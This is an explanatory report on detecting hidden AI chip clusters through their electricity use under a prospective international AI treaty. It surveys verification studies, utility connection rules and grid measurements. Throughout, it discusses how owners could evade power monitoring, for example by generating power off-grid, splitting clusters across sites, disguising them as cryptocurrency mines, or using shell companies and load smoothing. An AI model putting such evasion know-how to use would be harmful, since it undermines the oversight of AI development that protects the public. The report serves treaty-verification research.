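# Electric utilities, self-built power generation and hidden AI clusters

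## Hidden AI clusters and the parties that supply their electricity

An AI cluster is a group of specialised chips that work together to train or run AI models. The largest hold hundreds of thousands of chips and use about as much electricity as a small city. People who draft international agreements on AI tend to put their limits on clusters, since inspectors can find and count chips far more easily than code or ideas. But these limits also give some owners a reason to hide a cluster. A hidden cluster is one that is large enough to fall under an agreement's limits but that its owner has not declared to the inspectors. It still needs electricity, which in most places comes from a utility, the company or public body that delivers power to customers and meters it. If the utility has to know about the cluster, it could reveal it to others. An owner who builds a private power plant might avoid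 that risk, or might only replace it with other risks.

No treaty that limits computing is in force, and none looks close. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would start talks by November. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that month, they agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, even this agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks, and Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The existing limits on computing are one-sided. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* mentions new American steps, on 16 November, to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Wiblin's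 *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* still treats an AI treaty with China as something Washington might one day want.

Researchers have nonetheless written out what such a treaty could contain, in one case article by article. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside declared and monitored facilities. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip; 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.) Each government would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days, listing the location, type and number of the chips, and update it at least every 90 days.

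The threshold is low because of how long training takes. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, the elementary calculations a chip performs. Scher and colleagues estimate that a run of that size would take two years on 16 H100s and a little over a day on 10,000. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could therefore break the agreement over a weekend, while a few overlooked racks would need much longer.

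Every proposal of this kind has to deal with undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of these proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. They split enforcement into three jobs: monitoring chips in declared facilities, keeping new chips from being diverted, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. By their count, two of the eight proposals include no method for that search, five include checks on power consumption, and five include protections for whistleblowers.

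A more recent proposal targets chip production. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, several members of a research group argue for a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make only chips suited to running approved ones. Older chips would remain until the new ones replaced them. The group estimates that a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to disguise the work as ordinary commercial use of AI. The cheat would be concealing what a building is used for rather than the building itself.

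Many AI chips have not been traced to a facility, so some could be in hidden clusters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them but matched only 15% to particular facilities, according to figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch looked only for large sites, and many of the untraced chips are presumably in ordinary data centres. Still, Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

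Electricity use does not help detect the smallest violations, because sixteen H100s draw about as much power as sixteen American homes, which no utility would find unusual. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. Power suppliers become useful for detection from roughly ten thousand chips and tens of megawatts upwards, where a cluster is large enough to endanger the agreement and draws too much power to pass for an office.

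In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat proving that no actor has hidden data centres as a separate goal from checking declared ones. One of their methods is whistleblower programmes, which they think depend for their value on the "number and loyalty of accomplices". The electricity supply therefore matters for who must be involved as well as for how much power it provides. A collusion link is an outside party whose knowing help a hidden cluster needs, and who could therefore expose it. The utility is the obvious candidate, but it is one of several organisations between the power station and the chips.

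### From the power station to the chips

Transformers beside a power station raise the voltage of its electricity so that it can travel a long way with small losses. The station's owner usually sells the electricity to a utility or into a market. Electricity from different stations mixes on the same wires, so the owner does not know who uses its output unless it has a contract with a particular customer.

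High-voltage transmission lines then carry the power across the country. One company may own the lines while a separate grid operator continuously balances supply and demand by telling power stations to produce more or less. The operator mostly sees demand by substation, not by customer, but a new 100-megawatt load at a single point is still hard to miss. The operator also needs advance warning of such a load, because the network may need new equipment to serve it.

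The local utility takes power from the transmission network, lowers the voltage and delivers it to customers. A house shares a transformer with its neighbours. A customer who wants tens of megawatts will often need a dedicated substation, and the biggest customers connect directly to the transmission lines. Utilities call these customers large loads, meaning that each one's demand is big enough to need its own grid study; the threshold varies by jurisdiction. A meter sits where the utility's equipment ends and the customer's begins, and the utility bills from its readings.

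The site's owner or operator controls the equipment past the meter, which includes more transformers, batteries to cover short outages, cables to the racks, and power supplies that convert the current to the low voltage that chips use. From outside, the utility sees how much power goes in and when. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this information can help to expose undisclosed data centres but reveals very little about the computations inside them. Even fine-grained measurements from equipment within a data centre cannot yet reliably show what kind of work the chips are doing.

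The number of organisations involved varies by place. In parts of the United States, a single company owns the power stations, lines and meters, while other jurisdictions split these among separate companies. In China, state-owned companies run most of the grid.

A utility can provide excellent evidence of a cluster that a firm is hiding from its own government, because officials can ask for the utility's records. Its evidence could be nearly worthless when a government is hiding a cluster from other governments, since that government may own the utility or can order it to keep quiet. Scher and colleagues see this difficulty in their own plan, in which each state would collect the chips on its territory, because other states would get limited assurance from a search that the state might be sabotaging.

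### Power from the customer's side of the meter

Some sites generate part or all of their own electricity. Behind-the-meter generation is power made on the customer's side of the utility's meter, and the term covers sites both with and without a grid connection. Having a grid connection makes a large difference to secrecy.

A site that needs 150 megawatts might generate 100 and buy the other 50. The utility's meter would then show a customer a third of the real size, and perhaps one that looks like a different sort of business. But the utility would still have an account, a contract and a connection to maintain. It would normally want to know about any generator that runs in parallel with its network, because a badly connected one can injure line workers or disturb the supply to other customers. If the site wants the grid as a backup in case its generators fail, the utility has to plan for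 the full 150 megawatts. An investigator who relied on the meter reading alone would therefore underestimate the site, but the utility's connection file might show its real size.

An off-grid site makes all its own power, so it needs no account with a utility and adds no load for the grid operator to balance. This removes the utility and the grid operator from the parties who might know about the site, but adds those who sell the generators, deliver the fuel and repair the machines. In many places, an official also has to issue a permit. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used gas turbines to power its computing sites in Memphis, Tennessee, and nearby Southaven, Mississippi. Those sites were never secret, so they are evidence about what on-site power involves, but not about whether anyone could conceal it.

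A government may be able to involve even fewer parties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a state could generate substantial power covertly, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. Military personnel under orders would then run the plant, and no commercial supplier would sell electricity to the site. The paper describes no case of anyone doing this for AI.

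### What a supplier may know

Supplying a hidden cluster is not the same thing as helping to hide it. A supplier's involvement comes in four degrees:

1. Unaware: the supplier does not know that the site is a significant load. The owner of a distant power station that sells into a market is in this position.
2. Aware of the load but not its use: the utility knows the address and the megawatts, and believes that the customer runs, say, an aluminium smelter.
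3. Suspicious but not asking: somebody at the utility notices that the smelter takes no deliveries of ore, and decides that this is none of the utility's business.
4. Knowing: the supplier is aware that the site is an AI cluster and that it breaches the agreement, and goes on supplying it.

A utility that delivers 100 megawatts through its own substation almost certainly knows about the load, but it may not know what the electricity is used for. Even if it knows that its customer runs AI chips, it may be unaware of any breach, and knowing participation requires awareness of both the cluster and the breach. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the register of clusters goes to the coalition's technical body. Unless that body lets utilities consult the register, an honest utility cannot check whether a customer is on it.

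Only a supplier that knows about the hidden cluster is colluding, because collusion means taking part in a shared secret. The cluster's owner relies on that supplier's silence, and the supplier risks sharing the punishment because it chose to help. A utility that believes it is powering a smelter has not made that choice. A manager who suspects the truth is harder to classify, because some legal systems, including the American one, can treat deliberate avoidance of a fact as knowledge of it. A prosecutor might therefore consider him a colluder. But he has promised the owner nothing, and the owner cannot count on him to lie to an inspector.

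People who know only part of the story can still be useful witnesses, because Scher and colleagues' draft requires only "credible information" about dangerous AI activities to start the process that leads to a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The witness does not have to prove that the building contains AI chips. An address, the size of the electrical load and a reason to doubt the customer's story might be enough, because inspectors who get inside will recognise a data centre at once. The draft includes suppliers among the whistleblowers it would protect, voids any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting, and offers them asylum. However, the coalition's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, must approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory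 even if the witness's information is good.

A utility that sees nothing odd in its customer has no reason to call a treaty hotline, so someone has to question its staff or search its records. Baker and colleagues list interviews with personnel as a separate method from whistleblowing, and doubt their effectiveness because accomplices may lie undetected. An employee who was never an accomplice has much less to hide. A manager who suspected the customer has more to tell, but also some reason to fear that telling it will make them look guilty.

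Leniency is the usual inducement for a supplier that knowingly powers a hidden AI cluster to report it. A participant who reports a joint violation, usually the first to do so, receives reduced punishment or immunity. Competition authorities use leniency against price-fixing cartels, where each member has to worry that another will confess first. It gives little incentive to a supplier that has done nothing wrong.

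How useful the electricity supply is for exposing hidden clusters depends on two questions. The first is whether a utility must know what it is supplying, or can deliver a hundred megawatts for years while believing an ordinary story about its customer. The second is whether fewer people know about a site that generates its own power, or whether turbine sellers, fuel companies and repair crews take the utility's place.

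## What treaty-verification studies say about detecting clusters by power use

Four studies discuss in some detail how inspectors might find a hidden cluster through its electricity use. They use different names for the method, but all describe some form of power monitoring, which means searching electricity records or measurements for loads that look like undeclared computing. The authors think this can help detect a cluster of 100,000 chips. They are less sure how small a cluster it can detect, and how well it works when the owner generates the power. All four are desk studies based on datasheets, industry counts and earlier treaties. None of the authors searched a utility's records or measured a grid to see whether a data centre would stand out.

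### From chips to megawatts

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and colleagues put the draw of one H100 at 700 watts, so 100,000 of the chips alone would need 70 megawatts. Their estimate for the whole cluster is about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, because the servers also contain ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. They base it on Nvidia's datasheet for a complete server. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the same datasheet but use a rounder figure of one kilowatt per chip, so they give 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, where Scher and colleagues' ratio would give 13.

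Megawatts measure how fast a site uses electricity, while a utility mostly bills for the total over time. A year has 8,760 hours, so a cluster that draws 130 megawatts around the clock uses about 1,140 gigawatt-hours a year, as much as 100,000 American homes. A steady 10 megawatts comes to 88 gigawatt-hours. These totals assume that every server runs at full power all year, which few do, but they leave out the cooling plant and the losses in the building's power supplies. Adding 20% for those would raise 130 megawatts to 156.

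Newer chips need less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, whose cover bears the date November 2024, puts the improvement in computing per watt at about 1.6 times a year. After three years at that rate, the same computing needs about a quarter of the power:

| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | Power with H100s | Energy in a year | Power with chips three years newer |
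|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 11 GWh | 0.3 MW |
| 5,000 | 6.5 MW | 57 GWh | 1.6 MW |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 114 GWh | 3.2 MW |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 1,140 GWh | 32 MW |

A treaty would probably limit computing, but a utility measures power. Inspectors who searched only for loads above 10 megawatts would find 10,000 H100s but miss the same computing capacity in chips three years newer, because those chips would use less power.

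Better training methods also reduce the power a cluster needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. The load would drop from 13 megawatts to 1.3 with the same chips. According to the paper, the largest data centres will probably keep using large amounts of power, since their owners will use the savings to do more computing. The owner of a hidden cluster could instead use the savings to make it smaller.

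### Estimating computation from electricity

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, hope to use electricity to estimate a data centre's computation as well as to detect large loads. If investigators could measure the energy a site receives, they could convert it into an approximate number of operations and judge whether the site exceeds its permitted size. Wasil and colleagues warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

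Figures in the draft agreement show how coarse annual electricity records are as evidence. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach the draft's training limit in about 28 hours, using roughly 360 megawatt-hours, less than forty American homes use in a year. The site's annual electricity would be enough for more than 300 such runs. An inspector could therefore use a year's bill to estimate the most computing the site could have done, but not to determine whether one of those runs was illegal. Even that estimate depends on knowing which chips are inside. An investigator who assumed H100s when the owner had bought chips three years newer would underestimate the computing by a factor of four.

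Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the growth figures were too high. National totals would be little use for finding a cluster, because China uses roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year and 100,000 H100s would add about 1.1, or 0.01 percent. Investigators would need figures for a district or substation, and preferably for individual customers.

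The studies differ most on how to get power-use figures. Wasil and colleagues class power monitoring among "national technical means", an arms-control term for monitoring methods that one country can use without another's permission. They suggest stealing grid data through espionage or using devices that measure activity on the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten list utilities' cooperation as a requirement, which limits the method's use against a hostile government. Scher and colleagues expect governments to share electricity data fairly readily because it is less sensitive than other intelligence.

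These positions are more compatible than they seem. A spy inside a grid company might confirm a suspicion about one site, but searching the records of every large customer in a country is a much bigger task. Doing so regularly would probably require the utilities' cooperation or a government that can compel it. Wasil and colleagues concede that detailed consumption data would be hard to obtain, and call the method plausible in theory but "unproven in practice".

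### How small a cluster can be

Scher and colleagues are the most confident of the four groups. They rate power monitoring as very useful for international verification at 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, but not useful at 1,000 or below. They rate it lower for a government searching its own territory, as somewhat useful but not something to rely on, even though a government can get its own utilities' records. It can also demand sales records and inspect buildings, which would usually reveal more.

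They are confident partly because a site with hundreds of thousands of chips needs large transmission lines, which satellites can see. An owner could bury the lines, but the digging would take a long time and would itself be visible. Inspectors would then visit any site found to have an unexplained load. Scher and colleagues propose that, within days of the agreement's start, inspectors visit all sites with especially high or anomalous power use, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants, in case somebody had refitted one as a data centre.

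Splitting a cluster across sites makes it harder to detect by power use. In distributed training, several data centres work on one model over a network, so the chips need not share a building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 100,000 H100s split across twenty sites, 5,000 at each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes, which is too little, according to the paper, to be a useful sign of a secret data centre. The split might raise the cost of training by, say, 30%, and the paper assumes that a government determined to cheat would pay it. Partly for this reason, the paper recommends that a treaty track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding data centres.

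Aaron Scher co-wrote both papers, and their judgements are compatible. Together they place the limit of power monitoring between 5,000 and 10,000 H100s, or about 6 to 13 megawatts. That range is a judgement about which loads look ordinary and is not derived from utility data.

### A steady load of ten megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten give the fullest account of why a utility can easily see a load but learn little about what it powers. Demand at most commercial buildings rises and falls over the day, but a data centre's demand stays high and nearly flat because the chips run all night. An analyst with access to a utility's records could therefore search for large customers whose consumption hardly varies. At 10 megawatts, this search would find the hidden cluster, but also every other large customer with steady demand.

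Many facilities other than AI clusters use a lot of power continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, with only 70% confidence in the range. The count is probably too low, because it misses some company-owned data centres and many in China. American officials have also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. They average 75 megawatts each, several times what 10,000 H100s need, and the biggest can draw up to 500 megawatts. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and some large hospital and university campuses also run continuously.

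Cryptocurrency mines are perhaps the most troublesome of these lookalikes. A mine is also a building full of chips and fans, so if a utility asked about the noise, the heat and the flat demand, a customer hiding an AI cluster could explain all three by saying it runs a mine.

A treaty would leave fewer sites to investigate, since investigators could rule out every cluster on the official register. But the register would cover only AI chips, and most data centres do other work, so investigators would have to rule those out some other way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 estimate that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' power consumption. Public lists are also incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 large AI systems but estimates that these are only 10 to 20% of those in existence, even though most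 of the owners presumably had no reason to hide them from a treaty inspector.

Undeclared chips might also sit inside a declared data centre, where a large load is expected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests power accounting, in which inspectors compare the power the declared chips should draw with the power the site actually draws. An unexplained surplus could mean extra chips. The comparison becomes difficult when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary servers, as many do.

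This leaves inspectors with a long list of sites to visit, though a visit would settle most cases. Wasil and colleagues note that New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At that rate, foreign inspectors would need about 74 years to see 1,325 data centres. An AI treaty could allow many more visits. A government could also inspect the sites much faster with its own officials, but other countries would then have to trust what those officials reported.

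Clusters with smaller loads are even harder to detect. At 1 megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s, Koopmanschap and Barten can only estimate the number of comparable data centres at between roughly 1,325 and 30,000. Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses also have steady loads of this size. At 100 kilowatts, the United States alone has millions of similar customers.

Their overall ratings also fall as clusters get smaller. If nobody is hiding the site, they judge that power monitoring works at 100,000 H100-equivalents, partly works at 10,000 and 1,000, and fails at 100. If the owner actively conceals the site, they judge that it partly works at 100,000 and fails at every smaller size.

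### Power that no utility records

On-site generation is much of the reason for that last set of ratings. In an appendix, Koopmanschap and Barten call concealment from power monitoring "relatively straightforward at any scale", because the owner can generate electricity off the grid. They add that policies under which data centres bring their own generation may make on-site power plants normal.

This is true almost by definition as a claim about utility records, because their method searches the accounts of a utility's customers and an off-grid site is not a customer. It is much weaker as a claim about hiding a cluster. They do not examine who would sell the generators, how the fuel would arrive or what the neighbours would notice, and they list active concealment among the questions that need more study. Elsewhere in the paper they say that concealing a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents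 is difficult, which is consistent with the first claim only if that claim is limited to utility records.

The phrase "at any scale" is also too broad. A 5,000-chip site needs about 6.5 megawatts, and many factories and hospitals own generators of a few megawatts each. A site with 100,000 H100s needs a 130-megawatt power station that runs day and night, with enough fuel to generate more than 1,100 gigawatt-hours a year. The utility would have no record of either site's power use, but the larger site's owner would find its power station much harder to explain.

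*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* defines the search more broadly, as surveillance of existing grids and of off-grid generation, so an owner who leaves the grid would still be a target. The paper does not describe how the search for off-grid generation would work. It calls the covert supply of hundreds of megawatts for a distributed training run "non-trivial" for a government but feasible, and notes that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors. These reactors are good evidence that a navy can build and run compact power plants, but they don't show that it could put one beside a data centre without anyone noticing.

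On-site power also complicates one of Koopmanschap and Barten's better arguments. They treat electricity records and overhead images as independent checks, since an unusual electricity bill may reveal a cluster in an ordinary-looking building, and images may reveal one whose bill looks normal. An owner who builds a power plant removes the bill but adds a structure that can be seen from above. The checks are then no longer independent, and the owner gains only if the plant is easier to hide or explain than the bill was.

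Placing the data centre inside an existing power station, which Wasil and colleagues mention as a way of evading power monitoring, might avoid this trade-off. The station already has a reason to receive fuel and give off heat, and the cluster could take its electricity before any utility meters it. Wasil and colleagues do not work out the consequences, including who would have to know about the cluster. The station's managers could hardly overlook a customer taking 130 megawatts on their own site, so the power company would know at least as much as the utility would have. If the station normally supplied the grid, the grid operator might also ask why it was sending out less.

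### The electricity that diverted chips would need

A government that plans to cheat could start collecting chips before it signs. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed AI scenarios, considered this case in 2026 in *AI 2040: Plan A*. In that scenario, which the group recommends rather than predicts, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and American enforcement are competent. It is 80% confident that China would acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing by the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance that someone detects the project.

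At 1.3 kilowatts each, 1.5 million H100s would draw about 2 gigawatts and use 17 terawatt-hours a year. But the group counts in H100-equivalents, which it defined by processing performance in the *Compute Forecast* for the earlier AI 2027, so newer chips would need less electricity for the same count. If the diverted chips were three years newer than the H100 and efficiency had improved at 1.6 times a year, they would need about 0.5 gigawatts. If they were five years newer, they would need less than 0.2 gigawatts, about a tenth of the H100 figure. The lower figures seem more likely because the scenario's deal lies some years ahead, although the oldest chips may be the easiest to lose track of.

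Estimates of how many chips have already escaped tracking are similar. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips worldwide to remain untraced, and treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

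These numbers make a diversion of several hundred thousand chips believable. They are weaker evidence that the chips' electricity use could be hidden, because smugglers had to deceive American export officials, while a Chinese company that bought the chips had no treaty to break and little reason to mislead its own utility. The chips may well be running in ordinary data centres with ordinary electricity accounts.

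A government that gathered 1.5 million H100s in one place would need 2 gigawatts to run them, four times the load of the largest American cryptocurrency mine. It would be more likely to spread them out. With 10,000 chips per site, it would need 150 sites drawing 13 megawatts each, a noticeable addition to the 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size in the 2023 estimate. With 5,000 chips per site, each site would attract less attention, but there would be 300 of them. Every site would need a utility connection or its own generators, and staff to keep it running.

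## What a utility learns and must report when it connects a large load

Suppose a company asks a utility for 150 megawatts, enough for about 96,000 H100s and their cooling. Few places have that much spare capacity, so the utility usually has to study the request, build equipment and sign a contract before it delivers any power. In 2025, the Texas Legislature wrote parts of this process into law in *S.B. No. 6*. The law applies to new or expanded connections at sites above 75 megawatts, although the state's utility commission may lower that threshold. It covers the region run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the grid in most of the state.

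### From the application to the contract

A customer applying for a connection tells the utility where the site is, how much power it will need at peak, and when. In Texas the customer must also show that it controls the site through ownership, a lease or another legal interest, so the utility gets the name of a company with rights to the land. The customer must disclose any similar request elsewhere in the state that might lead it to drop this one, but it can anonymise competitively sensitive details. According to Utility Dive, ERCOT is tracking more than 438 gigawatts of large-load requests, equivalent to about 2,900 sites of 150 megawatts each. Nearly 90% of that demand comes from data centres.

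ERCOT therefore has a good idea of what kind of business most applicants run, at least as they describe it. But the Texas Act doesn't require customers to say what the electricity is for, which chips they will use or what they will compute. Utilities often ask about the type of business anyway, because a data centre and a steelworks strain a network differently. They don't need to know the make of the servers to assess that strain.

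The applicant may not be the company that will use the chips. Tanner, Belle and colleagues explain in *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (2026) that specialist developers build and operate many data-centre campuses and lease them to large technology companies. Investment funds often back these developers, and lenders may finance each project separately. The utility might then have a contract only with the landlord. It might not learn who is using the chips if a tenant arrives after the utility has finished its studies, or if the tenant rents computing time to somebody else.

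The grid operator can be even further removed from the user. PJM runs the grid across 13 states and Washington, DC, and an "eligible customer" there obtains transmission service on behalf of a large load. The definition in *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), issued by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission in the United States, includes electric utilities. PJM's legal customer may therefore be the local utility, and PJM would depend on that utility for much of what it knows about the site.

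The next step is the load study. Texas requires a fee of at least $100,000 for the first screening study, in which engineers add the new load to a computer model of the network. They check whether any line would overload and whether the voltage would stay within limits, including after a line or power station fails. To do this, they need to know how quickly the site will grow to full size and how its equipment will respond to a disturbance on the grid.

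Some false descriptions of a large load are harder to maintain than others. An aluminium smelter converts its supply to direct current and passes it through long rows of cells, whereas a data centre has thousands of small power supplies, usually with batteries behind them. An operator who described a data centre as a smelter would need an electrical model of a smelter, and the site's behaviour after opening might contradict that model. An operator who described an AI cluster as an ordinary data centre would have much less to explain.

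What engineers ask for also depends on where the load connects. In June 2026, FERC found that PJM's tariff, the rulebook for using its network, appeared unreasonable because it lacked adequate terms for large loads, including application, study and operating rules. The gap would affect much of PJM's new demand, since PJM expected its peak to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 of those.

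If the study finds that the network can carry the load, the utility builds whatever is missing. For 150 megawatts this probably means a dedicated substation and a high-voltage line. The utility's engineers agree on safety settings with the customer's engineers, and its crews work at the edge of the site for months. The crews will probably see rows of cooling units and a large building with few windows, and most of them could tell that it isn't a paper mill, but they have no reason to go inside and open a server rack.

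The contract gives the utility a legal counterparty and, because new equipment is expensive, some proof that the counterparty can pay. Texas law accepts a deposit, a direct contribution to construction costs or other security. Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* reports that the state's utility commission published a draft of the detailed rules in March 2026, which included substantial financial and disclosure obligations. Under that draft, a customer who withdrew would lose 80% of the security left after the utility had covered its costs. A customer who had posted $10 million would get back $1.2 million if the utility had spent $4 million.

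The draft also affects what the utility monitors after the load connects. Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections* describes a requirement that the customer operate at its contracted peak for five years to receive a full refund, so someone would have to compare promised and actual demand for years after the opening. A credit check might also lead the utility to a parent company that guarantees the payments, but if that company has good credit, the utility's finance department may not investigate further.

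### Running the site

Once power flows, the meter records the site's consumption, typically in 15-minute or hourly intervals. From this the utility learns how high demand peaks, whether it falls at night and how long any shutdown lasts. If a customer requested 150 megawatts for a warehouse and used 148 megawatts every night, the account manager would presumably notice that this was unusual for a warehouse.

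The utility also needs a way to reach the people who run the site. For most loads that connect directly to the transmission network after 2025, Texas law requires a procedure for cutting the load in an emergency, and any necessary equipment must be in place before the connection opens. The utility must try to coordinate such cuts with the customer, so someone at the utility will have to think about a 150-megawatt site at some point.

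The same law requires a customer to tell the utility about backup generators that cannot export power to the grid and can together supply at least half of the site's demand, which for this site means 75 megawatts. The utility passes the information to ERCOT, which can order the customer, through the utility, to run the generators or reduce its load when the grid is short of power.

### Power swings from AI training

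AI training can produce a more distinctive pattern of power use than a high, flat load. Each chip in a training run processes its own share of the data, then all the chips exchange results and update the model before starting again. They draw more power while calculating than while waiting for one another. Because they switch phases at nearly the same moment, the changes in power draw add up across the cluster. A full cycle can take anywhere from less than a second to many seconds.

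If each H100 dropped from 700 watts to 350 during the exchange, the load from 96,000 of them would fall by about 34 megawatts and rise again in every cycle. The real drop could be smaller or larger, depending on the model, the network and the software. When a fault stops the run, the load can stay low for minutes or hours. A cluster that answers users' questions should draw power more steadily from second to second, because thousands of unrelated requests start and finish at different times.

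The utility's ordinary billing meter would miss most of this, because a 15-minute total averages out swings that last a few seconds. Control rooms usually receive readings every few seconds, which may show that a load is unsteady without capturing the timing of its swings. Phasor measurement units measure voltage and current 30 or more times a second, so one at or near the site's substation could record the swings directly. Fault recorders sample even faster but often save only the moments around a disturbance.

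Grid operators have their own reasons to look at these recordings. POWER Magazine's *Bringing a Power Plant's Worth of Load Onto the Grid* (2026) describes data centres as "behaving nothing like the passive load" that the reliability rules were written for. Sudden drops in demand worry operators as much as rhythmic swings. When the voltage dips, protective equipment can switch a whole data centre to its batteries within a fraction of a second, leaving the grid with more generation than it needs. Utility Dive reports that, in a dispute over Texas rules for such events, a lawyer for the state commission argued that the danger grows with each large computational load. A cryptocurrency trade group replied that installing batteries to protect the grid was "neither practical nor economical at scale".

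Regular power swings of tens of megawatts would be decent evidence that a supposed paper mill contains synchronised computers. They would be weaker evidence of training, since other computing jobs can also start and stop together, and they would not show whether any training was legal. Substation recordings are even harder to interpret than measurements inside a data centre, because they combine the chips' power use with that of the cooling plant and everything else on the site.

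A steady load is even weaker evidence of what a site is running, because batteries, capacitors and software can all smooth a cluster's demand. Honest operators have good reasons to use them, since swings in demand can damage equipment. The rules that protect the grid from these swings will therefore tend to make AI training harder to detect from grid measurements. Software can also alter slower patterns in demand, so analysts cannot assume that every AI cluster runs constantly at full power. Tanner and colleagues cite a trial at an Oracle data centre in which a program cut the site's power by 25% for three hours by slowing or pausing less urgent AI jobs.

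### Non-disclosure agreements and shell companies

Developers often negotiate under a non-disclosure agreement, use a code name for the project and sign through a company that exists only for that site. Their motives are usually commercial, such as keeping land prices down or hiding plans from a competitor. A non-disclosure agreement normally keeps information from the public rather than from the utility, which signs it so that the customer will share more. A single-site company is a bigger obstacle, because the utility may never learn who is behind it if it pays its deposit and bills.

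Texas law requires some of the secrecy. It bars utilities from sharing what customers disclose about their duplicate requests, except with the state commission and ERCOT. ERCOT may obtain from the utility any information it needs to check compliance with the planning rules, but customer-specific details remain exempt from the state's public-records law. A state official might therefore be able to get the file on a suspicious site, but a journalist probably would not.

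A recent audit gives some idea of how much data-centre companies value this secrecy. Following a directive from the governor of Texas, ERCOT sent more than 250 questions to over 400 data-centre projects. According to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), 95% answered, but by 3 December only six projects, at most 1.5% of the total, had indicated they were open to having their individual answers published. ERCOT thought many objected to giving their exact coordinates, so it offered to publish only the county.

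The audit shows that a hidden cluster's owner could insist on confidentiality without standing out. However, the six projects do not measure how many utilities have signed non-disclosure agreements, and a company can refuse publication without having anything illegal to hide. More encouragingly for an investigator, nearly all of the audited projects answered a long official questionnaire when they expected their answers to stay confidential, although the audit went only to projects that ERCOT had already identified as data centres.

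### Reports to regulators and grid operators

A utility can know a great deal about a site that nobody else knows. Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity* describes a Harvard-led study that had to estimate how much electricity large American data centres use, because nobody officially counts it. The researchers multiplied each site's maximum capacity by the hours in a year and by a guess at the share of that capacity it uses, which the site's utility could have replaced with a meter reading. Their total of 82 terawatt-hours implies that the sites used about 58% of their capacity on average.

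American regulators began to close this gap in 2026, mainly because they feared that data centres would overload the grid. On 18 June, FERC ordered PJM to justify its tariff or propose changes. It suggested defining a "large load" as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts and a connection above 69 kilovolts. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) explains that FERC's orders to grid operators give guidance but do not impose one national tariff. In October, FERC still treated six such proceedings, one for each operator, as off limits for discussion, according to The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers*. Their outcome will decide what a customer must put in its application, and the requirements may differ by region.

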